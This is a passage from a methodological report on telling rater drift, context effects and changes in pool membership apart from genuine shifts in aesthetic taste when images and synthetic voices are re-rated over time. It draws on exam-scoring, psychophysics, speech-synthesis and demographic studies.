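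Donoghue and Sgammato tested these methods on simulated exams. They varied the number of papers from 50 to 1,000, the way of sampling them, the number of score levels and the size of the drift, and ran 1,000 trials for each of 78,750 combinations. When there was no drift, the paired test raised far too many false alarms with equal numbers of papers from each score level, and generally too many with the mixed sample. Its false-alarm rate was acceptable only with proportional samples. With the remedy, average false-alarm rates were between 1.2% and 2.2%, depending on the statistic, for every way of sampling the papers, well under the 5% that analysts usually accept.

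When drift was present, the best statistic detected it in 79% of trials on average, and the sum of squares detected it in 77%. Versions based only on which of two scores was higher did almost as well. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the smallest nonzero change in severity in the simulation was half a standard deviation of answer quality. Real drift may be much smaller, and small changes are hard to detect with only 50 papers.

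A team that expects to re-rate its pictures later should have two or more people rate each one at the start, because it cannot go back and collect more ratings from that time.

### Finding out which raters have moved

Trend scoring can show that a group of examiners has shifted without showing which of them did. For that, analysts use the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as the result of several separate influences. Uto gives a version with a term for time. In terms of the odds of a score of k rather than k − 1, it is

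log(P_k / P_k−1) = 1.7 · (θ_j − β_i − β_r − β_t − d_k)

Here θ_j is the ability of examinee j, β_i the difficulty of question i and β_r the severity of rater r. The term β_t is the average severity of all raters at time t, and d_k is the difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to a score of k. The constant 1.7 only sets the scale. This model can show that raters were stricter on average on Friday than on Monday. To let each rater's severity change separately over time, the analyst replaces β_r and β_t with a single rater-by-time term, β_rt.

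Suppose a rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, and the rater's severity then rises by 0.5. The log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall by 0.85, which lowers the chance of a 4 rather than a 3 from 50% to about 30%.

The model needs some overlap between raters and between periods. If one examiner reads Monday's essays and another reads Friday's, a lower average on Friday could mean stricter marking or weaker essays. Wolfe, Myford, Engelhard and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, faced this problem because each essay in the Advanced Placement English Literature exam, an American exam for high-school students, got only one rating. A panel of experienced examiners chose benchmark essays and agreed on a score for each. The researchers then gave the examiners copies during live marking, so that everyone rated some of the same essays.

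Even with overlap, each rater often has few ratings in each period. Uto's model helps by assuming that a rater's severity depends on the previous day's. In simulations where two raters scored each essay, this assumption reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28. However, when Uto set the model in advance to assume almost no drift, it smoothed away part of the real drift, and when it was set to assume a lot, steady raters appeared to drift.

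Raters can change in more than severity. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) describes three pairs of patterns. In primacy and recency, a rater's severity changes during the work. In centrality and extremism, the rater's scores gather towards the middle of the scale or spread out to its ends. In practice and fatigue, the rater becomes more or less accurate. In the simple rating model y = a + b · u + noise, these pairs are changes in a, b and the noise, respectively.

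On simulated data, Wolfe and colleagues' method identified raters with the first two kinds of pattern fairly well, particularly when the effects were moderate or large. But it had a better than even chance of detecting practice and fatigue only when those effects were very large, so a pool whose raters have slowly stopped paying attention could pass this kind of check.

### How much trained raters drift

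Studies of working raters disagree about how common drift is. Myford and Wolfe (2009) found in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* that some raters' accuracy changed significantly during the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam, while others changed how they used the score categories. Raters who drift in these different ways can need quite different corrections.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) uses a much larger data set, from English tests that about 1.7 million American students took in 2017. The scoring system slipped in answers that experts had already scored, which made up 5% of the answers each rater saw. 1,329 raters gave these answers 644,670 scores on a scale from 0 to 2. Their scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average, equivalent to one point on about every seventh answer. The raters'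 accuracy as a group did not change over time, although individual raters varied from day to day. Palermo measured the size of each error but not its direction, so the result is better evidence about accuracy than about severity. If raters who had been too lenient became too strict by the same amount, the measure would not change.

Drift was much more persistent among people who rated teaching. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) analysed ratings of lessons taught by 458 middle-school teachers over two years. The raters drifted most in their first days of observing, but they kept drifting for nearly two years and never converged on a common level of severity. If a company recruits many new aesthetic raters just before it re-rates its old pictures, much of its pool will be in this early stage, and the average rating may later shift.

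Fixed items can reveal drift that ordinary scores don't clearly show. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* found no significant trend in ordinary scores over the course of clinical exams, in which examiners watch one student after another. But the researchers had also inserted videos of the same performances at different points. Examiners scored these videos 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they came late rather than early, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

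### When there is no rubric

Exam bodies treat the expert score as correct when they respond to a rater who departs from it. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists three options: retraining the rater, having someone re-score the work, or dismissing the rater.

There is no correct score for whether a glossy illustration is more attractive than a plain one. If a pool in 2028 rates the same glossy pictures half a point lower than a pool did in 2025, the difference is the drift the researchers want to measure, not a mistake by either pool. Training the 2028 raters to agree with the 2025 ratings would remove that difference.

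A panel of art directors could agree on scores for a set of pictures, as the experienced examiners did for the benchmark essays. Comparing the pool's ratings with those scores would show how far the pool's taste was from the art directors' taste at the time. If the two groups' tastes later grew further apart, the pool's taste might have changed, or the art directors' might have. The old scores would not show a change in the art directors' taste, so the researchers would have to ask both groups to rate the pictures again.

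Some differences are still errors. Raters may have clicked at random, or a website may have started compressing its images. To check for carelessness, a study can include pairs that show a picture beside a badly blurred copy of itself. If attentive raters never choose the copy, and the pool chooses it 2% of the time in one year and 10% in the next, the share of random votes has risen from about 4% to 20%.

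Exam methods also treat some changes as severity that would count as changes in taste in aesthetics. Uto describes a model by Hoskens and Wilson in which a rater can become stricter on one question while staying the same on another. An exam body would see this as a fault in the marking, but when the items are pictures, a rater who becomes stricter only about glossy ones has changed in taste.

Suppose the average ratings of the old glossy and plain pictures have both fallen by 0.3. The analyst can't tell from the ratings whether the raters are stricter or like everything less, but this hardly matters for comparing image generators. If last year's generator averaged 4.5 and a new one averages 4.6 from the current raters, the analyst can add back the 0.3 and estimate the improvement at 0.4.

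But if the glossy pictures fell by 0.6 and the plain ones didn't move, no single correction works for every generator. A new generator that makes glossy pictures would need 0.6 added to its score to make it comparable with last year's scores, while one that makes plain pictures would need no correction. The comparison then depends on whether last year's or this year's taste should count, which can't be decided statistically.

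### Choosing the reference items

A reference item is an unchanged item that raters score again in later periods so that researchers can compare ratings over time. Aesthetic ratings have no correct answers to check against, so the comparison depends heavily on which items the researchers choose.

The fixed set has to cover more than one style. If every picture in it is glossy, a loss of interest in gloss looks exactly like stricter marking. The proportion of each style also affects the results, because the usual convention counts any movement in the average rating as a change in severity. Suppose every glossy picture loses 0.6 and every plain one stays the same. With ten pictures of each, raters appear 0.3 stricter, while gloss appears to lose 0.3 and plainness to gain 0.3. With eighteen glossy pictures and two plain ones, raters appear 0.54 stricter, while gloss appears to lose only 0.06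 and plainness to gain 0.54. The gap between the styles changes by 0.6 in both cases, so it is safer to report than either style's change relative to the average.

The fixed pictures should also vary in quality, because one that already averages 6.8 out of 7 has almost no room to rise. Pictures that about half the raters accept are the most useful for detecting a change in the standard for an acceptable picture, because a small shift in that standard will change many of the votes on them.

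Choosing pictures because they did especially well or badly the first time causes regression to the mean. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains a glossy picture and another that raters like equally, and each pair gets 26 votes. By chance alone, the glossy picture will win at least 18 votes in about 38 pairs. If an analyst keeps only those 38 as clear wins for gloss and has them re-rated a year later, the glossy pictures' share of the votes will fall from around 70% to about 50%, even though tastes haven't changed. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the pairs before looking at the votes, or by collecting fresh votes straight away and using only those as the baseline.

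The number of items limits what a study can show about a style, because ratings of pictures in the same style don't all change by the same amount. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each style. With five glossy and five plain pictures, the change in the gap between the styles then has a standard error of about 0.32, even with an unlimited number of raters. With 40 of each, it is about 0.11. A study with five glossy pictures can show that those five have lost favour, but it can't support much of a claim about glossy pictures in general.

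The researchers should also keep the fixed items secret. If they publish the pictures, raters may learn what other people thought of them, and a company could train its image generator to imitate the popular ones. The items are easier to keep secret when each rater sees only a few. At the 5% rate in Palermo's data, a rater who judges 200 pictures a day would see ten fixed items a day.

Even if the pictures are unmarked, people may remember them and repeat their old scores. The simplest solution is to give returning raters only reference items they haven't seen before. Researchers can then no longer track how an individual's opinion of a picture changes, but they can still compare one year's pool with the next.

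Raters may be able to tell that a picture is old even if they have never seen it before. An AI-generated picture from 2022 may have misshapen hands or a look that people now associate with early image generators. If raters mark it down for that reason, their judgment has changed, but the change may be about old AI pictures and have little to do with gloss. Separately, showing the picture alongside newer ones could also lower its score.

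### Items that wear out

Reference items can also become too familiar. A picture may spread online or turn into a joke, and people then react to its reputation. To measure the effect of repeated use, researchers can collect baseline ratings for every picture, then have raters score a randomly chosen half every month and store the rest. Suppose both halves average 4.5 at the start, and two years later the pictures in regular use average 4.1 and the stored ones 4.3. Repeated use accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.4-point fall, perhaps because raters are tired of those pictures or because some have leaked. Overuse can't explain the other 0.2, because the stored pictures fell by that much too, and nobody in the pool had seen them since the baseline.

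Because the stored pictures age, researchers testing whether people have come to like gloss less need recent glossy and plain pictures as well as old ones. If raters mark down only the old glossy pictures, those pictures have dated. If ratings of the new glossy ones fall too, that would suggest that people like the style itself less, provided the new pictures are equivalent to the old. Equivalence is hard to guarantee, since Pugach and colleagues found that even a painting and a photograph of the same scene could rank quite differently.

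The pictures whose ratings have moved most are the best evidence of a change in taste, so researchers should keep them in the set, even though exam bodies sometimes drop a question once its scoring has drifted. If researchers remove these pictures each year, only those on which opinion happened to stay the same will remain, and the rater pool will look far more stable than it is. They can still retire a picture that has become famous, but they should set the rule in advance and base it on something other than its ratings, such as how many copies a web search finds.

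When pictures have to be replaced, raters should score the old and new ones side by side for at least one round so that the two sets share a scale. Each handover adds some error. If each has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, nine in a row have a combined standard error of 0.3, which is as large as many of the changes researchers are trying to detect. Keeping even a few of the original pictures in use throughout lets researchers check the linked scores against a direct comparison with the first year.

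## Can old items look worse only because newer ones surround them?

Trend scoring mixes old items with new ones, so the old ones may get lower scores simply because the new ones are better. Psychologists call this a context effect, meaning a change in an item's rating caused by the other items the rater has seen. A detailed rubric may limit this effect in exams, but people rating pictures by how much they like them have no rubric.

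### Rating against a remembered average

In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge each item against one remembered average, which he called the adaptation level. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, describe it as a weighted average of all the relevant items a person has met, including those from before the session. An item at the adaptation level seems average, and people judge everything else by its distance from that point. With one weight, z, for the session and the rest for earlier memories, the formula is

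adaptation level = z · (session average) + (1 − z) · (average of earlier memories)

Suppose five old pictures have fixed qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and raters use a seven-point scale. They give a 4 to a picture at the adaptation level, and add or subtract a point for each unit of quality above or below it. The old pictures average 3. If the pictures the raters remember also average 3, the adaptation level is 3, and the picture of quality 4 scores 5. Five new pictures, all of quality 7, then join the session and raise its average to 5. If z is 0.5, the adaptation level rises to 4, and the same picture scores 4.

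Raters' memories of other pictures can lower the score by the same amount, even with no new pictures in the session. If raters see only the five old pictures, but the pictures they have seen in daily life now average 5, the adaptation level is again 4 and the picture again scores 4.

There is some evidence that people carry a standard like this with them. Birnbaum and Rouvere cite a 1963 study by Rethlingshafer and Hinckley, who asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten put it at 36 on average, students at 41, and people in their seventies at about 49.

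### Rating by range and rank

Allen Parducci developed range–frequency theory in the 1960s as an alternative. In his account, raters compare an item with the whole set of items they have in mind and not just with the average. The rating is a compromise between the item's position between the worst and best items (its range value) and its rank (its frequency value). Rashotte and Wedell (2012), in *Context effects on tempo and pleasantness judgments for Beatles songs*, give the equation, which for a seven-point scale becomes

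rating = 1 + 6 · [w · (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − w) · (rank − 1) / (N − 1)]

S is the item's quality, S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest qualities in the set, and N is the number of items. Ranks count upwards from the worst item, and w is the weight given to the range.

Take the same five old pictures and set w at 0.5. The picture of quality 4 is three-quarters of the way up by both measures, so it scores 5.5. When the five new pictures of quality 7 join the set, its range value falls to 3/6 and its frequency value to 3/9, and it scores 3.5. (This fall is bigger than the one in Helson's example because the calculation leaves out memory. Parducci's theory also allows for items from before the session.)

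The two theories differ over which new pictures matter. Suppose four of the new pictures have a quality of 6 and one has 11. They still average 7, so on Helson's theory the old picture still scores 4. On Parducci's theory, its score drops from 3.5 to 2.9 because the single outstanding picture has widened the range.

They also differ over the gaps between the ratings of old pictures. In Helson's example, the pictures of quality 3 and 4 are rated one point apart with or without the new ones. With Parducci's equation, they are 1.5 points apart in the old set but only 0.83 apart once the five pictures of quality 7 are added. A narrowing gap between the ratings of glossy and plain pictures could therefore mean that raters' preference for gloss has weakened, or only that adding better pictures has squeezed both into a smaller part of the scale.

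Birnbaum and Rouvere compared six theories by asking people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, while changing what others earned for the same work. Satisfaction depended on a salary's rank and on the highest and lowest salaries in the set, and only Parducci's range–frequency theory gave a consistent account of all the results. People may not judge pictures exactly as they judge pay, but this theory is the better starting point for predicting how new items will affect ratings of old ones.

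### Rating old synthetic voices again

Researchers in speech synthesis have re-rated old recordings on a large scale. Listeners usually score each recording from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the average is the mean opinion score, or MOS. In the Blizzard Challenge, which began in 2005, teams build synthetic voices from a common set of recordings and listeners rate the results. The organisers publish the audio and the scores, so later researchers can play the same audio to new listeners.

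These are mainly judgments of naturalness, which is close to aesthetic quality, but a voice can sound perfectly human and still be unpleasant. The ratings still seem to include some liking. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) included recordings of real people, and listeners gave professional speakers higher scores than amateurs, although all of them were human.

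Cooper and Yamagishi tested whether opinions of old synthetic voices had changed by putting 187 systems, including recordings of real people, into one listening test. The synthetic voices came from Blizzard Challenges between 2008 and 2016, three contests in voice conversion (making one speaker sound like another), and a newer set of open-source systems called ESPnet. The 304 listeners were native speakers of Japanese, though the recordings were in English. Each listener rated one recording from every system.

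The rankings changed little, with a correlation between old and new of 0.89 to 0.98 within each contest. The scores changed more. The typical difference between a system's old and new score was 0.09 points for ESPnet, but 0.76 for the 2011 Blizzard Challenge and 0.77 for the 2018 voice conversion contest. These figures measure the size of the difference and not its direction, so they don't show whether listeners had become harsher.

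If listeners' standards had risen steadily, the oldest contests should show the largest differences. The most recent systems did show the smallest, but the difference for 2008 was only 0.33, less than half that for 2018. Each contest had its own best and worst systems, and Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the large differences to the change in which systems were rated together. The listeners also differed from those in the original tests, so the study can't show how much of the change in ratings was due to context alone.

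Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and added four modern systems built with neural networks. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, report that the three older systems kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant. This is the squeezing that Parducci's theory predicts, although one lost difference is weak evidence because significance also depends on the number of listeners.

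The two sets of scores were collected nine years apart. Listeners in 2022 had probably heard much better synthetic voices in everyday life, so they might have given the old ones lower scores even if the test had included no newer systems. Le Maguer, King and Harte then ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 challenge. ADAPT's *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023), a summary from the Irish research centre where two of them worked, reports that a system's score was affected by the presence of both weaker and stronger systems. The modern systems still scored higher than the old ones.

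The three researchers recommend, for now, methods such as MUSHRA, in which listeners hear several versions of a recording together, along with a high-quality reference and at least one deliberately poor version. Such methods probably reduce the problem without removing it. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which MUSHRA scores still shifted with the proportion of good and bad samples, even though the deliberately poor versions stayed the same.

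### Taking away the weaker voices

Range-equalising bias is the tendency of raters to use the whole scale regardless of the quality of the items. To measure it, Cooper and Yamagishi started with their test of 187 systems and repeatedly dropped about half, keeping those with the highest scores. They ran the four resulting smaller tests with 200 new listeners, who rated overall quality after instructions that described how synthetic voices can sound unnatural.

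| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall in a system's score | Rank correlation with the first test, for the top 11 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 0.31 |

In the first test, none of the top 11 systems received a score of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The best synthetic voice of the 2011 Blizzard Challenge fell the most, from about 4.1 to about 2.8, and finished last. Its competition was very strong, since five of the 11 "systems" were recordings of real people. But listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, which suggests that they kept some sense of absolute quality.

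The top 11 were almost tied in the first test, so the correlation of 0.31 in the last row is weak evidence that the ranking collapsed. Only two of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly in that first test, and both kept their order. In the smallest test, 25 pairs differed significantly. A narrow set therefore helps listeners tell similar items apart, but its scores can't be compared with those from a wider set.

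Context may not explain all of these falls, because the first test used native speakers of Japanese and the later ones used native speakers of English, who may be better at hearing flaws in English. Comparing two of the later tests avoids this problem, since both used native English speakers. The 2011 voice fell by 0.89 among 23 systems and by 1.28 among 11. The extra 0.39 can't be due to the listeners' native language, but it is a rough figure because there were so few listeners.

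Even an effect of 0.39 on a five-point scale is larger than many of the changes in taste that a rater pool's owner might hope to detect. It can also build up unintentionally. Cooper and Yamagishi note that a well-known system, Tacotron 2, scored 4.53 when its developers introduced it in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. They stress that these tests differed in too many ways for a valid comparison, but one possible reason for the decline is that researchers kept testing Tacotron 2 against better and better rivals.

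### Comparing two kinds of session

Researchers can separate a context effect from a lasting shift by running two kinds of session at the later date, one where raters see only the original set and one where they see it mixed with new items. They should assign raters to sessions at random so that the two groups have similar tastes.

Suppose the old pictures averaged 4.5 in year one, when raters saw nothing else. Here are three possible results a few years later:

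| Old set alone | Old set mixed with new pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.9 | A context effect of 0.6 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | A lasting shift of 0.6 |
| 4.2 | 3.9 | A lasting shift of 0.3 and a context effect of 0.3 |

Someone who ran only the mixed session would get 3.9 each time and could not tell these cases apart.

The session that shows only the old set has to reproduce the original session, including the pictures nobody intended to use again. If a company showed raters 20 reference pictures among 200 others in year one and kept only the 20, it can't rebuild that session. Range–frequency theory suggests that the best and worst pictures are especially important to keep, since they set the ends of the range.

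Raters should also take part in only one kind of session, because those who have just seen the new pictures will remember them when they judge the old set. For this reason, Cooper and Yamagishi let each listener take part in only one of their tests. This is harder to arrange in a company whose raters judge new pictures all day, because even a session with only old pictures comes straight after hours of newer ones. A fall in that session's scores may therefore reflect the raters' recent work. The company could use raters who have been on other tasks for a while, or hold the session after a break.

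If scores for the old items fall in both sessions, that suggests a lasting shift in the raters, provided the pool still contains the same kinds of people. The researchers also have to check whether some styles fell more than others in the session with only the old set, since an equal fall across styles could just mean that raters are marking more strictly.

### Why comparisons between pairs are more robust

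Asking raters to choose between two old pictures largely avoids the problem. New pictures in the session may make both seem worse, but in the earlier examples they don't change which one seems better. In Helson's theory, both ratings fall by the same amount. In Parducci's, the gap between them shrinks, but the picture of quality 4 still has a higher range value and a higher rank than the picture of quality 3.

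That reasoning works for qualities people always want more of, but for many features of style, people like a moderate amount best. Rashotte and Wedell studied one such feature, tempo, by playing students a Beatles song at different speeds. Some heard mostly slow versions and others mostly fast ones, and everyone also heard some of the same versions in between. Students who heard mostly slow versions judged these shared versions faster than the other students did, but the tempo they found most pleasant moved towards the slow versions. How well students knew the song made no difference.

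Rashotte and Wedell suggest that a person's ideal is partly an average of recent and earlier experience. With pictures, this could reverse a choice. For example, a rater whose ideal gloss is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 would pick an old picture with a gloss of 3 over another with a gloss of 6, because 3 is closer to the ideal. After a session of new pictures with an average gloss of 8, the ideal might move to 5. The rater would then pick the picture with a gloss of 6, and an analyst might mistake this for a lasting change of taste. The effect may be narrower in practice, because in a further experiment students' preferred tempo shifted only for the song they had been hearing, not for similar songs. Still, using both kinds of session would be sensible for comparisons of style as well.

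Pairwise comparisons also can't show that people have come to like everything less. In the Bradley–Terry model, a picture with a strength of 1.4 beats one with a strength of 1.0 about 58% of the time. If people come to like both half as much and the strengths fall to 0.7 and 0.5, the result is still 58%. A pool could grow tired of AI-generated pictures and go on choosing between them as before. Adding a photograph or a painting would reveal the decline if people still liked that picture as much as ever, but not if they had tired of all pictures equally. Detecting such a general decline also requires some absolute ratings from sessions that contain only the old set.

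## How can a change in who is judging be told from a change in taste?

A company can keep its reference pictures and sessions the same and still have different people doing the rating. In the running example, a pool chose the glossy illustration over the plain one 59% of the time in year one and 70% in year two. A change in how strictly raters judge cannot explain the rise, and with 2,000 votes a year, neither can chance. To find out whether a change in the pool's members explains it, the analyst needs to know how each group within the pool voted.

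Say that the pool contains two groups:

| Group | Share of votes, year one | Share of votes, year two | Chose gloss, year one | Chose gloss, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The pool's average is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59 in year one and 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 80 = 70 in year two.

### Dividing the eleven points

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of dividing the difference between two averages. Demographers use it to compare death rates, for instance, between countries with different proportions of old people. With w for a group's share of the votes and m for how often it chooses gloss, the two parts are

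membership = Σ (w₂ − w₁) · (m₁ + m₂)/2

preference = Σ (m₂ − m₁) · (w₁ + w₂)/2

Group A's share of the votes fell by 0.30, and group B's rose by the same amount. On average over the two years, group A chose gloss 52.5% of the time and group B 80%. The change in membership therefore adds 0.30 × (80 − 52.5) = 8.25 points to the overall percentage choosing gloss.

In the preference part, group A adds 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 points, because its average share of the votes was 55% and its rate rose by 5 points. Group B adds nothing because its rate stayed at 80%. The membership and preference parts add up to 11 points, and three-quarters of that rise comes from membership.

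Averaging the two years is a convention, and other weights give a different split:

| Shares used to weight the change in preference | Preference | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Average of both years | 2.75 | 8.25 |
| Year two | 2.0 | 9.0 |

The answers differ because the group that changed its taste was also shrinking. Monthly figures can help an analyst choose between them. If group A came to like gloss in January, when it still cast 70% of the votes, the change in taste added 3.5 points at the time. If group A's share had already fallen, the change in taste added 2 points.

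Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, give a formula for continuous change. At any moment, the overall average changes by the average change within groups, plus a term that is positive when the groups with high values are growing fastest. If both changes in the example happen at a steady pace through the year, summing each term over the year gives 2.75 and 8.25 again.

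With 2,000 votes a year, the whole rise and the part attributed to changing preferences both have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The preference part is only a quarter as large as the whole rise, so chance could plausibly account for all of it.

A change in membership can even hide an opposite change in taste. If group A had fallen from 50% to 45% and group B from 80% to 75%, with the same shift in shares, the pool's average would have risen from 59% to 63% even though both groups liked gloss less.

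A trait can predict taste very well and still explain none of a change in a pool's measured preferences. If the two groups had kept their shares of 70% and 30%, group membership would have contributed nothing to the change, despite the 30-point gap between the groups. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes the same point about poverty. Race may help predict whether a person is poor, but the population's racial make-up can't explain much of a change in the poverty rate between two years if that make-up hardly changed.

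The most serious limitation is that the calculation counts any change within the analyst's groups as a change in preference. Group A might consist of painters, who choose gloss 40% of the time, and non-painters, who choose it 60% of the time. If the painters' share of group A's votes fell from a half to a quarter, the group's average would rise from 50% to 55% without anyone changing their mind. All 11 points would then come from composition, but the calculation would still attribute 2.75 of them to preference.

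### Reweighting to a fixed population

A company that publishes a figure every month can instead reweight the votes so that each group always has the same share. The average then rises from 59% to 62.5% if the company keeps year one's shares, or from 65% to 67.5% if it weights the groups equally. Both series remove the effect of the shift from A to B, but they describe different populations, so the company has to choose one and keep to it.

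Reweighting works only on traits that somebody recorded. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen got the location of Rapidata's raters from the system that distributed the tasks. The raters reported their own age and gender, and a large portion chose another gender category or did not answer. An analyst could probably weight that pool by country, but weighting it by gender would be much harder. The paper reports no other traits, though raters' views of gloss may depend more on whether they paint or have used an image generator than on their location, age or gender.

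Reweighting also works badly when a group has almost disappeared. If group A cast only 100 of 2,000 votes in year two and the company weighted them up to 70% of the total, the standard error of the average would be about 3.5 points, compared with 0.9 for the raw average. The people who cast those 100 votes may also be unrepresentative of the original group.

### Following those who stay and comparing those who arrive

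If the same people vote in both years, the analyst can give each person a separate baseline. These baselines are called person fixed effects, and in the simplest version the model is

rating = person's baseline + effect of the period + noise

The baseline accounts for everything about a person that stays constant, including traits that nobody recorded, so the painters in group A are no longer a problem. But someone who rates in only one period has no ratings from another period to compare, and so adds no information about the change. Many raters may be like this. Rapidata's raters, for instance, cast only about 15 votes each on average, across three different questions.

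The estimate therefore applies only to people who stay, and they may differ from those who leave, as with dropout from a panel. Those who stay have also had more practice. If regular raters come to prefer glossier pictures, the cause might be a change in taste outside the pool or the experience of judging thousands of pictures.

Comparing arrival cohorts helps with practice. An arrival cohort is all the raters who gave their first rating in the same period, and at that first rating none of them has any experience of the task. Here are three invented results for the share of votes that go to the glossy picture:

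| 2025 arrivals, first ratings | Same people a year later | 2026 arrivals, first ratings | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 59% | 75% | The company recruited different people |
| 59% | 64% | 59% | Practice changed the people who stayed |
| 59% | 64% | 64% | Something changed for everyone, perhaps taste |

The third result is the best evidence for taste drift, but it isn't proof. A new screen layout could have affected everyone, or practice could have moved the old raters by five points while the company happened to recruit newcomers who liked gloss five points more. That coincidence is less likely if recruitment records show that the company advertised in the same places and paid the same rate in both years.

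### When one generation replaces another

People mostly enter and leave a country's population by growing up and dying. Researchers rarely have panels long enough to follow these changes, but they often have surveys that put the same question to a new sample every year or two. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh criticizes the tendency to assume that public opinion changes because individuals change their minds, when the public may now be made up of different people. He shows how to separate the two effects using repeated surveys, and applies the method to American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988.

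The method relies on birth cohorts, meaning people born in the same year or range of years. Surveys in 2025 and 2035 will question different people born in 1980, but both samples represent the same cohort. A change within cohorts suggests that people have changed their minds, while a change that comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones is called cohort replacement.

A simple version fits a straight line to each influence:

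liking = constant + b · survey year + c · birth year

If b is 0.3 points per year, c is 0.2 points per birth year, and the average birth year of the respondents rises by 8 over a decade, change within cohorts contributes 10 × 0.3 = 3 points and cohort replacement contributes 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 points. This assumes both trends are linear. If only people born after 2000 like gloss more, a single slope for all birth years will describe the change poorly.

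Replacement of older cohorts by younger ones can account for the smaller part of a change, even over almost twenty years. Davis's *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories* compared American surveys from 1954 and 1972–73 on tolerance of Communists and atheists. Tolerant answers rose by about 23 percentage points on average. Cohort replacement itself accounted for about 5 points and the better education of younger cohorts for about 4, which leaves more than half the rise to other causes. Political tolerance is not taste, but the result is a reason not to assume that slow cultural change must come from generations dying out.

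An apparent change in taste within a birth cohort can still come from a change in who answers. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change*, studied how well the American and German general social surveys represented different cohorts between 1980 and 2012. The biases were fairly small and stable. Most of the change in them occurred within cohorts, which Gummer interprets as a change in the climate for surveys rather than an effect of new generations. If the people born in 1980 who still answer surveys in 2035 are unusually fond of galleries, a decomposition by birth year will misclassify the difference as a change in individual taste.

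### Why age, period and cohort cannot be separated

Change within a cohort has two possible sources. People may have changed because they grew older, which is an age effect, or because something happened to everyone, which is a period effect. Many researchers would like to estimate both, along with the effect of being born at a particular time. The data alone can't do it, because

survey year = birth year + age

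Any two of age, birth year and calendar year determine the third. Suppose that in one population, everyone's liking for gloss rises by one point each calendar year, regardless of age or birth year. In a second population, the calendar year has no effect, but people gain a point with each year of age, and those born each year start a point higher than those born the year before. In both populations, someone born in 1995 gains a point between 2025 and 2026, a 30-year-old in 2026 scores a point higher than a 30-year-old in 2025, and everyone scores the same within any one year. No survey, however large, could tell the two populations apart.

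If the slopes for age, period and cohort are α, π and γ, then α + k, π − k and γ + k fit the data equally well for every value of k. Two sums do not depend on k: α + π, which is the change a cohort goes through from one year to the next, and π + γ, which is the difference between people of the same age in successive years. Only the straight-line parts of the three effects are impossible to separate, so an analyst could still detect a bend or a sudden jump, such as one in 2023 that affected every age group at once.

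To go further, researchers add an assumption:

- They may assume that one slope is zero, for instance that growing older does not affect liking for gloss after the age of 30. All the change within older cohorts is then a period effect.
- They may assume only a direction. If a cohort's liking rises by 0.3 points a year and ageing can't increase it, the period effect is at least 0.3.
- They may replace birth year with a cause that they can measure, such as whether someone grew up with image generators, provided that this cause accounts for the whole cohort effect.
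- Multilevel models often treat the effects of particular years and cohorts as random departures from an average. The software then produces an answer, but the answer depends on an assumption that is harder to see.

A more modest approach is to describe what each cohort did. Fosse, in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, returns to the demographer Norman Ryder's "comparative cohort careers", the paths that different cohorts follow through age and time. This approach uses combinations of effects that the data can determine and doesn't claim to isolate a pure effect of age.

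The same equation applies to a rater pool, where today's date equals the date of arrival plus the time since arrival. But a company can assign start dates at random, which a sociologist can't do with birth years. For example, it can recruit 400 people in January and randomly choose half to start immediately and half to start in July. In July, both halves have come through the same recruitment and vote on the same date, but only one has practice. The difference between their votes estimates the effect of practice, provided that similar people drop out of each half.

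### A film poll with twice as many voters

Every ten years the British film magazine Sight and Sound asks critics and other experts to name the ten greatest films. The critics' poll had 145 voters in 2002, 846 in 2012 and 1,639 in 2022. For the 2022 poll, 88 advisers helped draw up a list of nearly 4,000 people to invite, according to Sight and Sound's *Poll position* (2023).

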